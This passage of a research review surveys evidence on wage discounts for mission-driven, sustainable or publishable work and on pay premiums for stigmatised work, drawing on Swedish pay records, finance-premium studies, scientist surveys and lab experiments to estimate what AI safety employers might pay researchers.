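Swedish pay records come closer to measuring the value of a mission. Krueger, Metzger and Wu (2026) ask in *The Sustainability Wage Gap* whether people accept lower pay to work in environmentally sustainable industries. They study men in Sweden's private sector from 2001 to 2017, because the army had tested most of them for reasoning ability and traits such as persistence and emotional stability.

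The researchers asked 300 people online to rate how sustainable 95 sectors are, and classed the top fifth as sustainable. Education, social work and recycling rank near the top, and oil extraction, coal mining and plastics manufacturing near the bottom. The researchers then compared men in the same occupation and year, adjusting for schooling, experience, test scores, family and place of residence. For example, they compared an accountant at a recycling company with accountants in other industries.

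| Comparison | How much less the sustainable jobs pay |
|---|---|
| All workers | 8.4% |
| Workers in occupations that are spread across many industries | 12.7% |
| Workers who never moved between sustainable and other sectors | 9.7% |
| The same worker before and after such a move | 5.1% |
| The same worker, around a mass layoff at his firm | 5.0% |
| The firm with the best environmental rating in its industry, against other firms there | 4.1% |
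| The same comparison of firms, following individual workers | 1.6% |

Ability seems to matter much less here than it did for the biologists. Among men who moved between sectors, Krueger and colleagues find a pay gap of about 5%, whether or not they compare each man's pay in one sector with his own pay in the other. The army's tests may already capture most of the differences in ability that would otherwise distort the result.

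The gap is almost twice as large among those who never moved. One explanation is that the people who care most about sustainability find a suitable industry early and stay there. Krueger and colleagues think this is possible but warn that these men may differ from the rest in other lasting ways.

### Testing the rival explanations

Sustainable industries might be better places to work in other ways. Krueger and colleagues had people rate the same sectors for work-life balance, career prospects, job security, physical demands, governance and social responsibility. Adjusting for all these ratings leaves a pay gap of 10.9%, slightly larger than before. Adjusting instead for official records of things like dismissals, sick days and parental leave leaves a gap of 6.4%.

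The pay gap doesn't close as careers progress, which counts against the idea that workers accept low pay at first because they expect faster raises. The gap is between 7% and 10% at every age the researchers check from 30 to 55. Men who worked in a sustainable sector at 30 still earned 1–3% less in later decades, wherever they worked by then. Pay rises somewhat faster for those who stay with a sustainable employer, but after more than ten years they still earn about 4% less.

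Shorter hours don't explain the gap either. In a separate labour survey, full-time workers in sustainable sectors were about four percentage points more likely to work at least 40 hours a week. That survey has no test scores, so the comparison is rougher.

Krueger and colleagues also find that a firm's workers earn about 1.5% more in years when it attracts more bad news about its environmental, social or governance record. Besley and Ghatak's model would predict this if staff came to value their employer's mission less. But the increase could also be a bonus for dealing with the crisis, and much of the news has nothing to do with the environment.

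### What the Swedish gap may be measuring

Workers in the Swedish data may accept lower pay to help others directly rather than to help the environment, since several of the sectors rated most sustainable are ones like social work, education and health care. Adjusting for perceived social responsibility doesn't shrink the gap, but one survey rating may not capture what a nurse or teacher values about the job. Krueger and colleagues also sort sectors by greenhouse gas emissions per worker, which gives a gap of about 6%. The gap is small and not statistically significant in sectors that have low emissions but aren't seen as sustainable. Perceptions therefore seem to matter more than measured emissions, which makes sense if the gap reflects workers' beliefs about their jobs.

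Some polluting industries may also pay more because people dislike working in them, as experiments find for work that people consider immoral. Oil and car companies may also earn high profits and share them with staff. Comparing firms within an industry reduces the effect of profit differences between industries, and the pay gap is then only 4.1%, or 1.6% when the researchers follow individual workers.

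The comparison within industries also most closely resembles a choice between two AI labs with different reputations for safety. For a $600,000 job, a gap of 1.6–4.1% would be roughly $10,000–$25,000 a year. AI researchers might feel more strongly about their employer's mission than the average Swedish worker feels about sustainability, so this estimate is at best a rough starting point.

The gap also falls from 16.3% at the fifth percentile of wages to 3.3% at the 95th. This fits a fixed sum better than a fixed share of pay, although it compares different people, as does the Californian evidence against a fixed sum. Still, it is a reason not to assume that an 8% average discount would apply to some of the best-paid employees in the world.

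### Does finance pay for talent?

If finance pays more because it makes better use of talent, a gifted AI researcher should be able to earn the higher pay there. If it pays more because its firms share unusually high profits with their staff, such jobs may be few and hard to get.

Célérier and Vallée (2015), in *Returns to Talent and the Finance Wage Premium*, find strong evidence for talent as an explanation of higher pay in finance. Most French engineering schools admit students by their rank in a national competitive exam, which has more than 80 hours of tests over three weeks. Célérier and Vallée sort the schools into ten groups by selectivity and match them to surveys of graduates' pay from 1983 to 2011.

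Célérier and Vallée found that French engineers in finance earned 25% more on average than those in other industries. Each step up in a school's selectivity went with 6.5% higher pay in finance and 2% higher pay in other industries, so the return to talent was about three times as high in finance. Compounded over the nine steps from the least to the most selective group, those rates would raise pay by about 76% in finance and 20% elsewhere. When they allowed for the higher return to talent in finance, the average premium fell to 2.4% and was no longer statistically significant.

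Célérier and Vallee get a similar result when they measure talent by how young people were when they graduated, which lets them compare graduates of the same school, and when they track people who moved into finance from other industries. The abstract of the published version (2019) calls the returns to talent "significantly higher" in finance but doesn't repeat the threefold figure. It attributes the difference to scale. A slightly better decision is worth far more when it applies to a billion dollars than to a million, so firms compete hardest for the people they trust with the largest sums.

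For a safety employer, this means that the average pay gap with finance understates what the ablest researchers give up.

### Or does it share its profits?

Swedish records point to a different explanation. In *Since You're So Rich, You Must Be Really Smart*, Böhm, Metzger and Strömberg (2022) use the same kind of army test scores as the sustainability study, and estimate comparable scores for women from school grades. Average pay in Swedish finance rose from 110% of pay in the rest of the private sector in the mid-1980s to 170% in 2014. But finance workers' scores did not rise from 1990 to 2017, either on average or at the top, as they should have if finance had been bidding for ever more talented people.

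Pay in finance rose at every level of talent, and in almost all of its 30 most common occupations, including secretaries and doorkeepers. Böhm and colleagues calculate that talent and education together explain at most 20% of the rise. Growing profits that firms share with employees account for up to half.

High pay should normally attract more applicants until the premium shrinks. Böhm and colleagues suggest two reasons why this didn't happen in finance. People mostly enter finance when they are young, so an experienced worker in another field can't easily switch when pay rises. Family ties and local connections also seem to help people get jobs there, although the evidence is only suggestive.

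The French and Swedish studies partly disagree because they cover different people. The French data cover graduate engineers, while the Swedish data include everyone who works in a bank or an insurance company. Financial firms could reward exceptional engineers very highly and also overpay their secretaries.

An earlier version of the Swedish paper, Böhm, Metzger and Strömberg (2018), helps to reconcile the two. It finds that engineering was an exception in Sweden, where more of the top engineering graduates went into finance over time. But the increase in top engineers going into information technology was about ten times as large, while manufacturing lost many of them. Finance was not the main destination even for the graduates financial firms seemed most eager to recruit. The paper also finds that workers in information technology scored higher on talent than those in finance, although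 they were paid less.

The two studies still differ on why the premium grew. Célérier and Vallée find that the return to talent in French finance nearly tripled between the 1980s and 2011, and that this accounts for the growth. Böhm and colleagues find that changes in the return to talent can't explain the growth in Sweden. Neither result settles the question for AI researchers, who have similar training to the French engineers but may have spent years in a field that trading firms only partly value.

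If finance pays for talent, a trading firm's salary is a fair estimate of what a nonprofit's most talented researchers turned down. But if pay in finance is high because firms share profits with a limited number of staff, the nonprofit would do better to ask applicants what offers they have.

### Finance against technology

In *Careers in Finance*, Ellul, Pagano and Scognamiglio (2026) use online CVs to reconstruct the careers of 11,255 American professionals from 1980 onwards. The CVs don't state pay, so the researchers assign each job the average pay for that occupation, industry and year.

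To compare whole careers, they calculate a certainty equivalent, the fixed yearly pay that a worker would find as attractive as the uncertain pay of a real career. Suppose a career has an even chance of paying $100,000 or $400,000 a year. The average is $250,000, but someone who values every doubling of pay equally would find a guaranteed $200,000 just as attractive.

For very risk-averse people, a career that begins in asset management or investment banking is worth $113,000 a year in wages, compared with $87,800 for high tech and $72,250 for services. These figures leave out executives' bonuses and shares. Ordinary banking and insurance offer no such advantage, so the finance premium comes mostly from a small part of the industry.

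That premium has fallen. The first ten years of a career in asset management or investment banking were worth about 50% more than in high tech for people who started work in 1990, and about 20% more for those who started in 2006. When Ellul and colleagues include executives' bonuses and shares, the difference disappears for the 2006 entrants.

This seems to contradict the Swedish finding that pay in finance kept rising relative to other industries. Part of the difference comes from the comparison group. Ellul and colleagues compare finance with high tech, which was also becoming much better paid, while Böhm and colleagues mainly compare it with the whole private sector. Ellul and colleagues also follow people who entered in the same year, instead of comparing everyone employed at one time. That can't be the full explanation, since Böhm and colleagues also examine careers over time and find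 that discounted earnings in Swedish finance also rose strongly.

In the American figures, everyone with the same occupation in the same industry and year is assigned the same wage, so they don't show how much more the best quantitative researchers earn than average ones. If talent earns as much extra in American finance as it did in France, the true premium for the best people could be much larger. The last group in the pay comparison also started work 20 years ago, and pay at today's trading firms may be very different.

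### How entrants respond

Ellul and colleagues also test whether changes in career pay affect where people start. When the premium for asset management and investment banking rises by one standard deviation, the probability of entering high tech falls by one percentage point, about a tenth of its usual level. The effect is statistically significant only for people with a master's degree or a doctorate, which suggests that finance and high tech compete mainly for advanced skills. Most safety-relevant researchers have one of these degrees.

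The value of the first ten years' pay predicts where people go better than starting pay, which does not predict it at all. A safety nonprofit that raises its starting salaries but offers little progression might attract fewer people than it expects. However, the study cannot show that pay caused these choices, because something else, such as a boom in one industry, could have raised both pay and hiring there.

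Entrants can also misjudge how long high pay will last. *The Long-Term Consequences of the Tech Bubble on Skilled Workers' Earnings* (Hombert and Matray, 2018) follows skilled workers in France who joined the technology sector during the late-1990s boom. They started on higher pay than similar workers in other sectors but earned 6% less fifteen years later. Hombert and Matray find that neither the kind of people who joined nor the ordinary business cycle explains the reversal. If AI pay followed a similar course, a researcher who chose a safety nonprofit during the boom would give up much less pay over her career than she would expect from her job offers at the time.

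## Surveys of what scientists say they would give up

Pay records cover only the jobs that employers offered. Survey researchers can ask scientists about jobs that nobody has offered them, such as the same post with and without the right to publish. They can also reach people who would never apply to a company.

People who want to work in industry tend to value freedom less to begin with. Roach and Sauermann (2010), in *A taste for science?*, surveyed over 400 doctoral students in science and engineering. Those who preferred industry had a weaker taste for science, which in this study includes an interest in basic research, than those who preferred an academic career. They also cared more about salary and access to resources, and were more interested in work close to a finished product. An average for all scientists would therefore overstate what companies' applicants will give up for freedom.

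### The price of the right to publish

Sauermann and Roach (2014), in *Not all scientists pay to be scientists*, surveyed over 1,900 doctoral candidates in science and engineering who were about to look for jobs. They estimated the price of publishing, meaning the extra pay a candidate would need to accept a job that doesn't allow it.

*The Price of Silence*, an earlier version of the study by Sauermann and Roach, covered 1,400 life scientists. Sauermann and Roach asked each scientist for their reservation wage, the lowest pay they would accept, for several industry research posts that differed only in their opportunities to publish. A scientist who would accept $100,000 with the right to publish and $118,000 without it has a price of 18% for giving up that right.

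Scientists in the larger survey needed a median of 18% more pay to give up publishing, according to Harvard Business Review's *Scientists Require Higher Pay If They're Not Allowed to Publish* (2015). That is the same as accepting about 15% less to keep publishing. This is close to the 13% discount that Stern found in biologists' offers from outside academia, although the survey used a very different method.

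Candidates varied widely around the median. Some would not give up publishing at almost any price, while 24% put no value on it. Over a third of the candidates most likely to look for research jobs in industry would give it up for no extra pay. Some life scientists seemed to regard publishing as a burden.

In a hypothetical example, 100 equally able candidates want jobs in industry, and 35 of them would give up publishing without asking for more pay. If companies have 30 jobs that forbid publishing, they can fill them all without paying extra. The market pay differential is zero, even though most candidates care about publishing.

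By this logic, Stern's biologists should have faced little or no wage discount, since few of their offers ruled out publishing. They did face one, possibly because employers were competing for the most able candidates, who valued publishing more.

The price was higher among candidates who cared about peer recognition or contributing to society, and lower among those who cared more about money. Sauermann and Roach (2011) add in *Not All Scientists pay to be Scientists* that some people publish to move to better-paid jobs. An employer that lets them publish may be able to pay them less only for a while, because they may later ask for more pay or leave.

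An AI lab that restricts publication might still satisfy researchers who mainly want their safety findings to be used, if it shared those findings privately with other developers. That would do little for researchers who want recognition or a better next job.

### Why able candidates cost more

Sauermann and Roach find that candidates who thought highly of their own ability, and those who trained at top universities, wanted more extra pay to give up publishing because they cared more about it. But abler candidates also expected higher pay whether or not they could publish, so they were no cheaper to hire than others, even when an employer allowed publishing.

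For example, an ordinary candidate might accept $100,000 with the right to publish and $110,000 without it, while a stronger candidate would want $125,000 and $160,000. Allowing publication saves a company $10,000 on the first candidate and $35,000 on the second, but it still pays the second $25,000 more. The discount is relative to what the same person would otherwise demand, so an employer can't expect to hire excellent researchers at ordinary salaries just by letting them publish.

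An employer that forbids publication can save money by hiring people who don't care about publishing, but they will tend to be less able. Their motives could also affect their work. *Taste for Science, Academic Boundary Spanning and Inventive Performance* matches survey answers from scientists and engineers in industry with their patents. Those motivated by intellectual challenge, independence and contributing to society produced more novel and influential inventions. None of these motives is the wish to publish, so such an employer could still look for people who have them.

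The evidence on ability is weaker than the evidence on pay because it relies on candidates' opinions of their own ability and on where they trained. Candidates who overrate themselves would probably ask every employer for too much pay.

### What professors would pay for funding and time

Scientists value other things besides publishing. *Productivity Beliefs and Efficiency in Science* (Bertolotti, Myers and Tham, 2025) uses a survey in which American professors were asked how much salary they would give up for research money and for time. The professors imagined that their university had offered them new terms for five years, and stated the lowest salary they would accept. Two offers added $250,000 or $1 million in guaranteed research funding. A third removed all administrative duties, and a fourth added 20 hours of duties a month in exchange for higher pay.

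The median professor would give up 10 cents of salary for each extra dollar of research funding. At that rate, $250,000 in funding would be worth a pay cut of $5,000 a year, less than 4% of the median salary of $140,000.

Time was worth much more. The median professor would pay $68 to avoid an hour of administration, which is more than the roughly $56 an hour that someone earns on the median salary and the median 48-hour week. At $68 an hour, getting rid of the median 5.8 hours of weekly administration would be worth about $20,000 a year, or 15% of the median salary.

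This suggests that a safety nonprofit could cheaply make research jobs more attractive by hiring an administrator. Relieving five such professors of six hours of paperwork a week each would be worth about $100,000 a year to them in total.

Professors with higher hourly pay would give up more money for an hour of free time. This counts against the idea that people sacrifice a fixed sum however much they earn. It is only indirect evidence about mission or autonomy, because better-paid people would be expected to value free time more.

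How much salary a researcher would give up for research funding depends partly on what she thinks she could achieve with it. Bertolotti and colleagues use this relationship to estimate how productive professors believe they are. Even after adjusting for field and many other characteristics, they find that a professor at the 90th percentile believes she is about 30 times as productive as one at the 10th. Similarly, an AI researcher with an ambitious plan for using a lab's computers might accept a large pay cut to get access to them, while a colleague without such a plan might accept none.

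Salary still mattered a great deal to these professors, all of whom had chosen academia. In the study's model, raising the average professor's salary from the 10th to the 90th percentile increases her satisfaction by roughly 60%. The same percentile increase in administrative duties lowers it by about 20%, and the same increase in guaranteed funding raises it by only a few percent.

The survey went to 131,672 professors. Only 3.33% completed it, and the analysis uses 4,003 of those responses. Such a low response rate could badly distort the results, but the checks are reassuring. Respondents had similar grants and publication records to those who didn't reply, although their universities had 4–6% less research funding. The survey's organisers also randomly varied the rewards and reminders, which changed how many people replied. Bertolotti and colleagues used this variation to test whether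 people more willing to respond gave different answers, and found little sign that they did.

### Autonomy at different stages of a career

German academics also dislike administrative work. *Does new public management repel talent?* (Schubert, Kroll and colleagues, 2025) reports a choice experiment in which participants chose between imaginary jobs that differed in several ways at once, so that researchers could work out how much each feature mattered without asking about it directly. Faculty at leading technical universities tended to avoid jobs with heavy administrative burdens and high expectations for raising outside funds. This tendency was strongest among researchers with strong track records and those who worked across disciplines.

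Funders and managers often add reporting requirements to make sure researchers spend money well. If safety researchers share these academics' preferences, such requirements could discourage the best candidates most.

The kind of freedom researchers want seems to change over their careers. *Career choices in academia* (Janger and Nowotny, 2013), another choice experiment, found that early-stage researchers wanted independence soon and a path to a permanent post, while later-stage researchers preferred jobs that let them easily take up new lines of research. Both groups also valued good salaries, strong colleagues and available grants. A safety organisation that offers a new graduate complete freedom on a one-year contract may therefore give her the independence she wants but not the path to a permanent post.

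### From intentions to exits

Surveys about leaving are easier to check than surveys about pay, because researchers can wait and see who leaves. Dreier, Goethner and Lawson (2025) did this in *Matching or Clashing* for scientists in the German state of Thuringia. Of the 7,785 academics who received invitations in December 2019 and January 2020, 18.1% responded. A random subset answered questions about moving to the private sector, and 469 of them gave complete enough answers to be included.

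Dreier and colleagues combined three questions about whether respondents planned to join a company, how likely they were to do so, and how often they looked at private-sector jobs. They also asked whether respondents had received an offer from a company or recruiter since 2015 as a result of their research. In June 2023 they looked up each respondent's employer online and found that 54 people, or 11.5%, had moved to the private sector.

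The table shows approximate exit rates, calculated from the correlations that the study reports.

| Intention to leave for industry | Job offer from industry | Share of sample | Share who had moved by 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | Yes | 15% | 25% |
| High | No | 28% | 21% |
| Low | Yes | 18% | 6% |
| Low | No | 39% | 2% |

Intentions to leave for a company predicted exits far better than offers did. Three and a half years later, about 22% of people with high intentions had joined a company, compared with about 3% of those with low intentions.

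Dreier and colleagues go further and conclude that people who had an offer but no wish to leave were the least likely to move. This conclusion depends on a statistical correction for traits that the survey didn't measure, such as personality and informal networks. Without the correction, this group moved slightly more often than people with neither an offer nor a wish to leave. Only about five people in the group with offers but no wish to leave moved, so it is safer to conclude that offers rarely tempted scientists who wanted to stay.

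People were also more likely to move if they were dissatisfied with their current jobs or felt that working for a company would suit their idea of themselves. For a safety nonprofit worried about losing staff to frontier labs, the German results suggest paying more attention to who is unhappy than to who has been approached. But a lab might offer several times a nonprofit's salary, and the study doesn't record how much the companies in Thuringia offered. It also can't show whether an offer changes what someone wants, because many of the offers came before the survey.

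### How quickly intentions change

Career intentions can shift within months when the terms of the work change. *Before the Exodus?* (Azoulay, Sadun and Scur, 2026) surveyed American doctoral students and postdoctoral researchers in biomedicine in March 2025. The new administration had just frozen most federal grants and loans, an order it later rescinded, and had begun cancelling research grants and revoking student visas. Azoulay, Sadun and Scur had noticed how anxious postdocs were while interviewing them for a study of how laboratories are managed.

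Agarwal's *Study Shows Early-Career Scientists in the U.S. Are Rethinking Their Future* describes a survey that asked respondents how they felt now and how they had felt six months earlier. The share who said they were likely to stay in academia fell from 66% to 44%. The share likely to stay in the United States fell from 93% to 72%, with a larger drop among foreign researchers. The share satisfied with or neutral about having pursued a doctorate fell from 92% to 76%.

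People may remember the past as better than it was, which would exaggerate the change. Harvard Gazette's *Survey of young researchers raises concerns over future of science in U.S* (2026) reports that about a quarter of respondents had answered the question about their doctorate before the end of 2024, and that their earlier answers showed no such bias. But that check doesn't cover the questions about staying in academia or in the country. Only 916 of more than 13,000 people replied, about 7%, and those most upset by the changes may have been the most likely to answer.

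Sadun acknowledges that people don't always act on their intentions. As a rough estimate, if people whose intentions changed behaved like the German scientists in Thuringia, a shift of 22 percentage points would produce only about four extra moves to industry per 100 people over three and a half years. The American figure could well be higher, because half of the German scientists had permanent posts, while students and postdocs have to find new jobs soon.

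Azoulay and colleagues point out that young scientists also have the least to lose by changing course. If an AI employer changes its mission, its junior researchers might therefore be the first to reconsider staying, although unvested equity could keep them from leaving in a way that a university post would not.

### What hypothetical answers can miss

A scientist who says she would give up $50,000 to choose her own problems doesn't lose any money by saying it. She may not have thought about what the money would buy, or she may be bad at imagining a job she has never had. To test for careless answers, Bertolotti and colleagues also asked professors what they would pay for fast internet at home, which should have little to do with their research. If the same people named high prices for everything, the prices would partly reflect how they answer surveys. They found some sign of this, but the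 effect was small.

People may also give answers that make them look good. A scientist might not like to admit that she would keep her results secret for a small raise. Many doctoral candidates admitted that they would do it without any raise, so embarrassment can't have shaped every answer. The pressure to look good is probably stronger when the question is about a moral purpose, especially if colleagues or future employers might see the results. Answers can also be biased in the other direction if people think an employer will use them to set pay.

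Asking the same person about two similar jobs removes some of these errors. If a candidate overstates her reservation wage by 10% for both jobs, the percentage gap between the two wages stays the same. The comparison doesn't help if she exaggerates her dislike of one job. Researchers can reduce that problem by giving the answers real consequences, for example by using people's ratings of job adverts to decide which employers they hear from.

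A survey can also miss the people whose answers would differ most. The professors in Bertolotti's sample had all stayed in academia, so the sample left out people who valued research freedom little enough to leave for better pay. A survey of current safety researchers would likewise miss people who trained in the field and then left for better pay.

Sauermann and Roach avoid this problem by surveying doctoral candidates before they choose a career, which is a major strength of their work. But these candidates have little experience of the jobs they are valuing.

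### No price from AI researchers

No survey of machine-learning or AI safety researchers seems to have measured how much pay they would give up for autonomy, for the right to publish or for work on alignment. The MATS alumni survey doesn't measure this, and questions about motives or trust in employers wouldn't either. A researcher could trust one lab much more than another and still refuse a pay cut to work there.

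Employers have acted as if publishing matters to AI researchers. In December 2016, Apple's director of AI research, Russ Salakhutdinov, announced that the secretive company would begin publishing some of its AI work. The aim was to attract and keep researchers, according to SiliconANGLE's *Apple to start publishing its artificial intelligence research* (2016). This suggests that secrecy was making it harder for Apple to recruit, but it doesn't show how much extra pay would have solved the problem.

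Employers can't simply apply the doctoral candidates' median price of 18% to AI salaries either. On a $600,000 salary, that would be $108,000 a year, which is far too high if the price is closer to a fixed sum than to a fixed share of pay. AI researchers may also value publishing more or less than other scientists do.

Sauermann and Roach's method would suit this question well. A survey could ask researchers for the lowest pay they would accept on a lab's alignment team and on its capabilities team, with the same shares, computing power and publication rules. The difference would show how much the research topic is worth to them in pay. The survey could then change one condition at a time, such as whether the alignment researcher can choose her own problems, which would show how much autonomy is worth.

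A survey about AI safety jobs would have to include people who could do safety research but don't, such as those on capabilities teams and at trading firms, so that it doesn't cover only the most committed. Whoever runs it would also need to keep the answers from employers, who could use them to set pay.

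## Experiments on mission, pay and who applies

Experiments can avoid some of the weaknesses of surveys and pay records. Researchers offer people real paid work and randomly choose who hears about a good cause or a higher wage, so differences in ability should not explain the results.

### Does a good cause lower the pay people ask for?

*Social Responsibility Messages and Worker Wage Requirements* (Burbano, 2016) tested whether such messages change the pay workers will accept, using two websites for short freelance jobs. On Amazon Mechanical Turk, which offers small online tasks for a few cents each, Burbano posed as a company and recruited 500 people. Her analysis covers the 434 left after she dropped careless answers and likely repeat participants. While they waited to hear whether they qualified for a one-minute job interpreting an image, most read about the company's gifts to charity,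 and the rest saw only a notice asking them to wait. Everyone then marked which payments from zero to 30 cents they would accept. The company drew one payment at random and gave the job only to people who had accepted that amount, so nobody could gain by misstating the lowest pay they would accept.

People who had read about the gifts asked for 14.0 cents on average, and the others asked for 15.8 cents. This difference of about 11% was only marginally significant, but the message had a much larger effect on workers with perfect ratings from past employers. Without it, these workers asked for about 7 cents more than other workers, but with it they asked for only about 1 cent more.

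Burbano then worked with a real start-up that was hiring for data entry on Elance, where jobs typically pay tens or hundreds of dollars. Some applicants read that the company wanted to have a positive impact on the community and the environment. They bid $73 on average, 44% less than the $131 average for other applicants. But only 79 people bid, and the gap falls to about $30 without the most extreme high bids. Those who read the message were also told that the company hoped they would support its efforts, which some may have taken as a hint to bid low.

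The work itself had no particular social benefit in either experiment. Burbano measured how much workers value having a responsible employer. For AI researchers, this resembles a choice between two labs with different reputations more than a choice between the alignment and capabilities teams at one lab.

Workers may have asked for less pay because they expected the company to treat them well, rather than because they supported the cause. In a survey after the Mechanical Turk job, people who took the gifts as a sign that the company would treat its workers well had asked for less. Once Burbano controlled for this expectation, feeling good about working for the company made no clear difference. These are only correlations, but if this expectation explains the lower pay requests, a purely selfish worker would also accept less from a responsible employer.

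*Is ESG Making the Job Market More Polarized?* describes a larger experiment that Rauter and his colleagues ran in Brazil with one of Latin America's largest job-matching platforms. Job-seekers rated realistic but invented job adverts in a survey designed to give them a reason to answer honestly. Some adverts mentioned good environmental, social or governance (ESG) practices. On average, job-seekers valued such a signal at 10% of average wages. It interested them about as much as a meal allowance or a private pension, and about 60% as much as being able to work from home.

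In *ESG Is the Most Polarizing Nonwage Amenity*, Colonnelli, McQuade and colleagues (2025) find that job-seekers' opinions differed more about ESG than about any of the 17 other benefits studied. Preferences for ESG were strongest among highly educated, White and politically liberal job-seekers. Most AI researchers are highly educated, so the Brazilian average may understate how much they care about an employer's conduct. But they disagree about which conduct is responsible. A promise to build advanced AI carefully might attract one researcher and put off another who thinks nobody should build it.

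### Extra pay for work that people think is wrong

Adam Smith explained the high pay of opera singers partly by the public's contempt for their profession, and predicted that their pay would fall if opinion changed. Schneider, Brun and Weber (2024), in *Sorting and wage premiums in immoral work*, test whether people still demand more for work they consider wrong. They asked students and members of the Swiss public to rate the morality of various industries, and arms manufacturing, tobacco wholesaling and lending were among the lowest rated. Each standard deviation drop in an industry's moral rating was associated with 7–15% higher hourly pay, after adjustment for age, experience, managerial duties and other characteristics. As with the Swedish pay gap for sustainable work, something else about these industries might explain the difference.

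To rule this out, Schneider and colleagues created small labour markets in a Zurich laboratory. The 240 participants first played a game in which they could earn more by lying about a die roll, possibly at the expense of another player and a UNICEF fund for treating malaria. About 28% lied at least once for their own gain.

They then competed in groups of six, over 15 rounds, for jobs advising a client on which of ten options to choose. In neutral markets, advisers recommended one of the nine options that earned money for both the client and UNICEF. In immoral markets, they had to recommend the one option that paid the client nothing and reduced the donation, and assure the client that it was the best.

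Wages averaged about 2.60 francs more in the immoral markets than in the neutral ones, where they settled near 2.90 francs. The gap did not shrink as participants watched others earn the higher wage. The gap came from people who had not lied for gain in the game. In the immoral markets, these non-liars offered to work only 62% of the time, compared with 91% for the liars, and more than a fifth of the non-liars never offered to work. In the neutral markets, almost everyone offered to work, and the two groups asked for nearly the same pay.

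Participants may have refused jobs to reduce the harm, since a firm that found no adviser gave its client no bad advice. A second experiment, with 354 participants, removed this reason by having computer-controlled workers take any of the four jobs in each market that people turned down. In the immoral version, workers chose a false statement about gun deaths for Americans to read. They also moved donations from Everytown for Gun Safety, which campaigns against gun violence, to the National Rifle Association, which campaigns against gun regulation. Few participants considered such a transfer ethical. In the moral version, workers chose a true statement and moved donations the other way.

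Workers could also pay 0.20 francs to reduce the immoral transfer or increase the moral one. Someone who cared only about the outcome therefore had as much reason to take the immoral job as the moral one. The table separates participants who had lied for gain in a similar game from those who had not.

| Kind of work | Sought the work: had not lied for gain | Sought the work: had lied for gain | Average pay asked: had not lied for gain | Average pay asked: had lied for gain |
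|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immoral | 79% | 97% | 1.98 francs | 1.13 francs |
| Moral | 96% | 98% | 0.81 francs | 0.76 francs |
| Neutral | 98% | 97% | 1.28 francs | 1.13 francs |

Honest participants again avoided the immoral work, although refusing it changed nothing and taking the job would have let them reduce the harm. One person left rather than take part, giving up substantial earnings even though they knew that leaving would not affect the donations. In the last five rounds, immoral work paid about 1.6 times as much as moral work.

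Schneider and colleagues registered their hypotheses in advance for this second experiment but not for the earlier one, whose registry entry (Brun, Schneider and Weber, 2020, in *Sorting and wage premiums in immoral work*) dates from three years after the sessions. The lack of advance registration is less of a concern because the second experiment had similar results.

### No discount for doing good

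In an experiment in Zurich, moral work paid no less than neutral work, and honest participants were no more likely than the others to take it. They wanted extra pay to do harm but would not accept lower pay to do good.

This seems to conflict with Burbano's results. One possible reason is that her workers knew nothing about the employer and may have taken its good works as a sign that it would treat them fairly, while everyone in a university laboratory could expect to be paid. The moral task was also small, and the experimenters had chosen the cause. A good cause may still attract people without making them willing to work for less. Schneider and colleagues cite a 2019 field experiment in which a firm that advertised its work as socially oriented received substantially more applications.

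If AI researchers behave like the Zurich participants, the amount of pay they would give up to work on alignment depends on what other job they could take. A researcher who thinks capabilities work is dangerous might turn down $600,000 on a capabilities team for $450,000 at a safety nonprofit. If she considers trading harmless, she might still expect the nonprofit to match a $600,000 offer from a trading firm. Her objections would raise pay on capabilities teams only if labs couldn't fill their posts without people like her.

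In an online survey a few days before the first Zurich experiment, the people who later lied for gain were more willing to work in industries that others consider immoral. By analogy, capabilities teams might attract people who worry less about harm. But many people on those teams may believe that their work is good for the world, so their views on AI risk could influence their choice of job more than their honesty does.

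Some researchers join a lab because they hope to make it safer from the inside. The second experiment suggests that many others with moral concerns would stay out even if they could do some good there. But the people who did take immoral jobs paid to improve the outcome about 34% of the time, compared with 17% for those in moral jobs. Schneider and colleagues had expected the opposite. They suggest that higher wages made the payment easier to afford, or that people wanted to make up for what they were doing.

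### Can an employer argue people out of it?

If a lab could persuade researchers that its work is good, it might not have to pay them extra. In *How malleable is the aversion to stigmatized work?*, Schneider, Schonger and Schurtenberger (2025) ran a laboratory experiment to test whether arguments about an industry change how much pay people require to work for it. Participants wanted substantially more pay for a job that helped market tobacco than for a similar job without the stigma. Some then received arguments that the tobacco industry uses, and others received arguments from one of its opponents. Neither set changed how much pay they required, apparently because they already had firm views.

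The workers in Burbano's experiment were learning about an unfamiliar employer, while most people formed their opinions of tobacco long ago. Opinions about AI are newer, so a student might be easier to persuade than someone who has argued about AI risk for years. Experienced safety researchers have already heard a lab's arguments, so a lab that wants them to accept less pay would probably have to change what it does.

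### Higher pay for public service in Mexico

Mission-driven employers often worry that good pay will attract the wrong people. In 2011 the Mexican government wanted to hire 350 community development agents to work in some of the country's poorest and most violent areas. Government Executive (2013) reports that the organisers thought they needed above-average wages to attract skilled workers, but feared that a very high salary would attract people who only wanted the money.

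Dal Bó, Finan and Rossi (2013), in *Strengthening State Capabilities*, tested this fear during the recruitment drive. They randomly assigned 65 recruitment sites to advertise a monthly wage of 5,000 pesos (then about $500) and 41 to advertise 3,750 pesos (about $375). The 2,254 applicants took a three-hour exam covering intelligence, personality and motivation for public service.

The higher wage attracted people of higher ability. They had earned about 820 pesos a month more in their last jobs than applicants at the lower wage, and scored 0.19 standard deviations higher on the intelligence test. They also scored about 0.09 standard deviations higher on motivation for public service, although the organisers had feared that higher pay would attract less motivated people.

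The evidence on motivation is weaker than that on ability. Applicants described their own motives, and those competing for the better-paid job had more reason to make a good impression. Dal Bó and colleagues asked everyone to sign an honour code and found no sign of exaggeration. But reports of past behaviour were mixed. Applicants at the high-wage sites were about 10 percentage points less likely to report doing charity work in the past year, and equally likely to report volunteering. It is safer to conclude that higher pay did not noticeably reduce commitment than to conclude that it increased commitment.

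Higher pay also made it easier to fill posts. Among people the programme selected for an offer, 43% took the job at the lower wage and 58% at the higher one. Most of the difference came from people recruiters could not reach after the exam, some of whom may have lost interest or found other work. Pay mattered most for unattractive postings. When the job was more than 200 kilometres from home, about 25% of the people recruiters reached accepted it at the lower wage and about 80% at the higher one.

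Dal Bó and colleagues combine the effects on applications and acceptances into a supply elasticity of about 2.15. For every 100 agents the programme could hire at 3,750 pesos, it could hire about 171 at 5,000. If it paid everyone the same, each extra agent would add about 6,800 pesos a month to the wage bill, because the first 100 would also get a raise. This elasticity is uncertain, since the increase in applications was not statistically significant. J-PAL's *The Role of Financial Incentives in Recruiting Public Sector Employees* also notes that the experiment did not examine how well the extra recruits did the job.

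### The opposite result in Uganda

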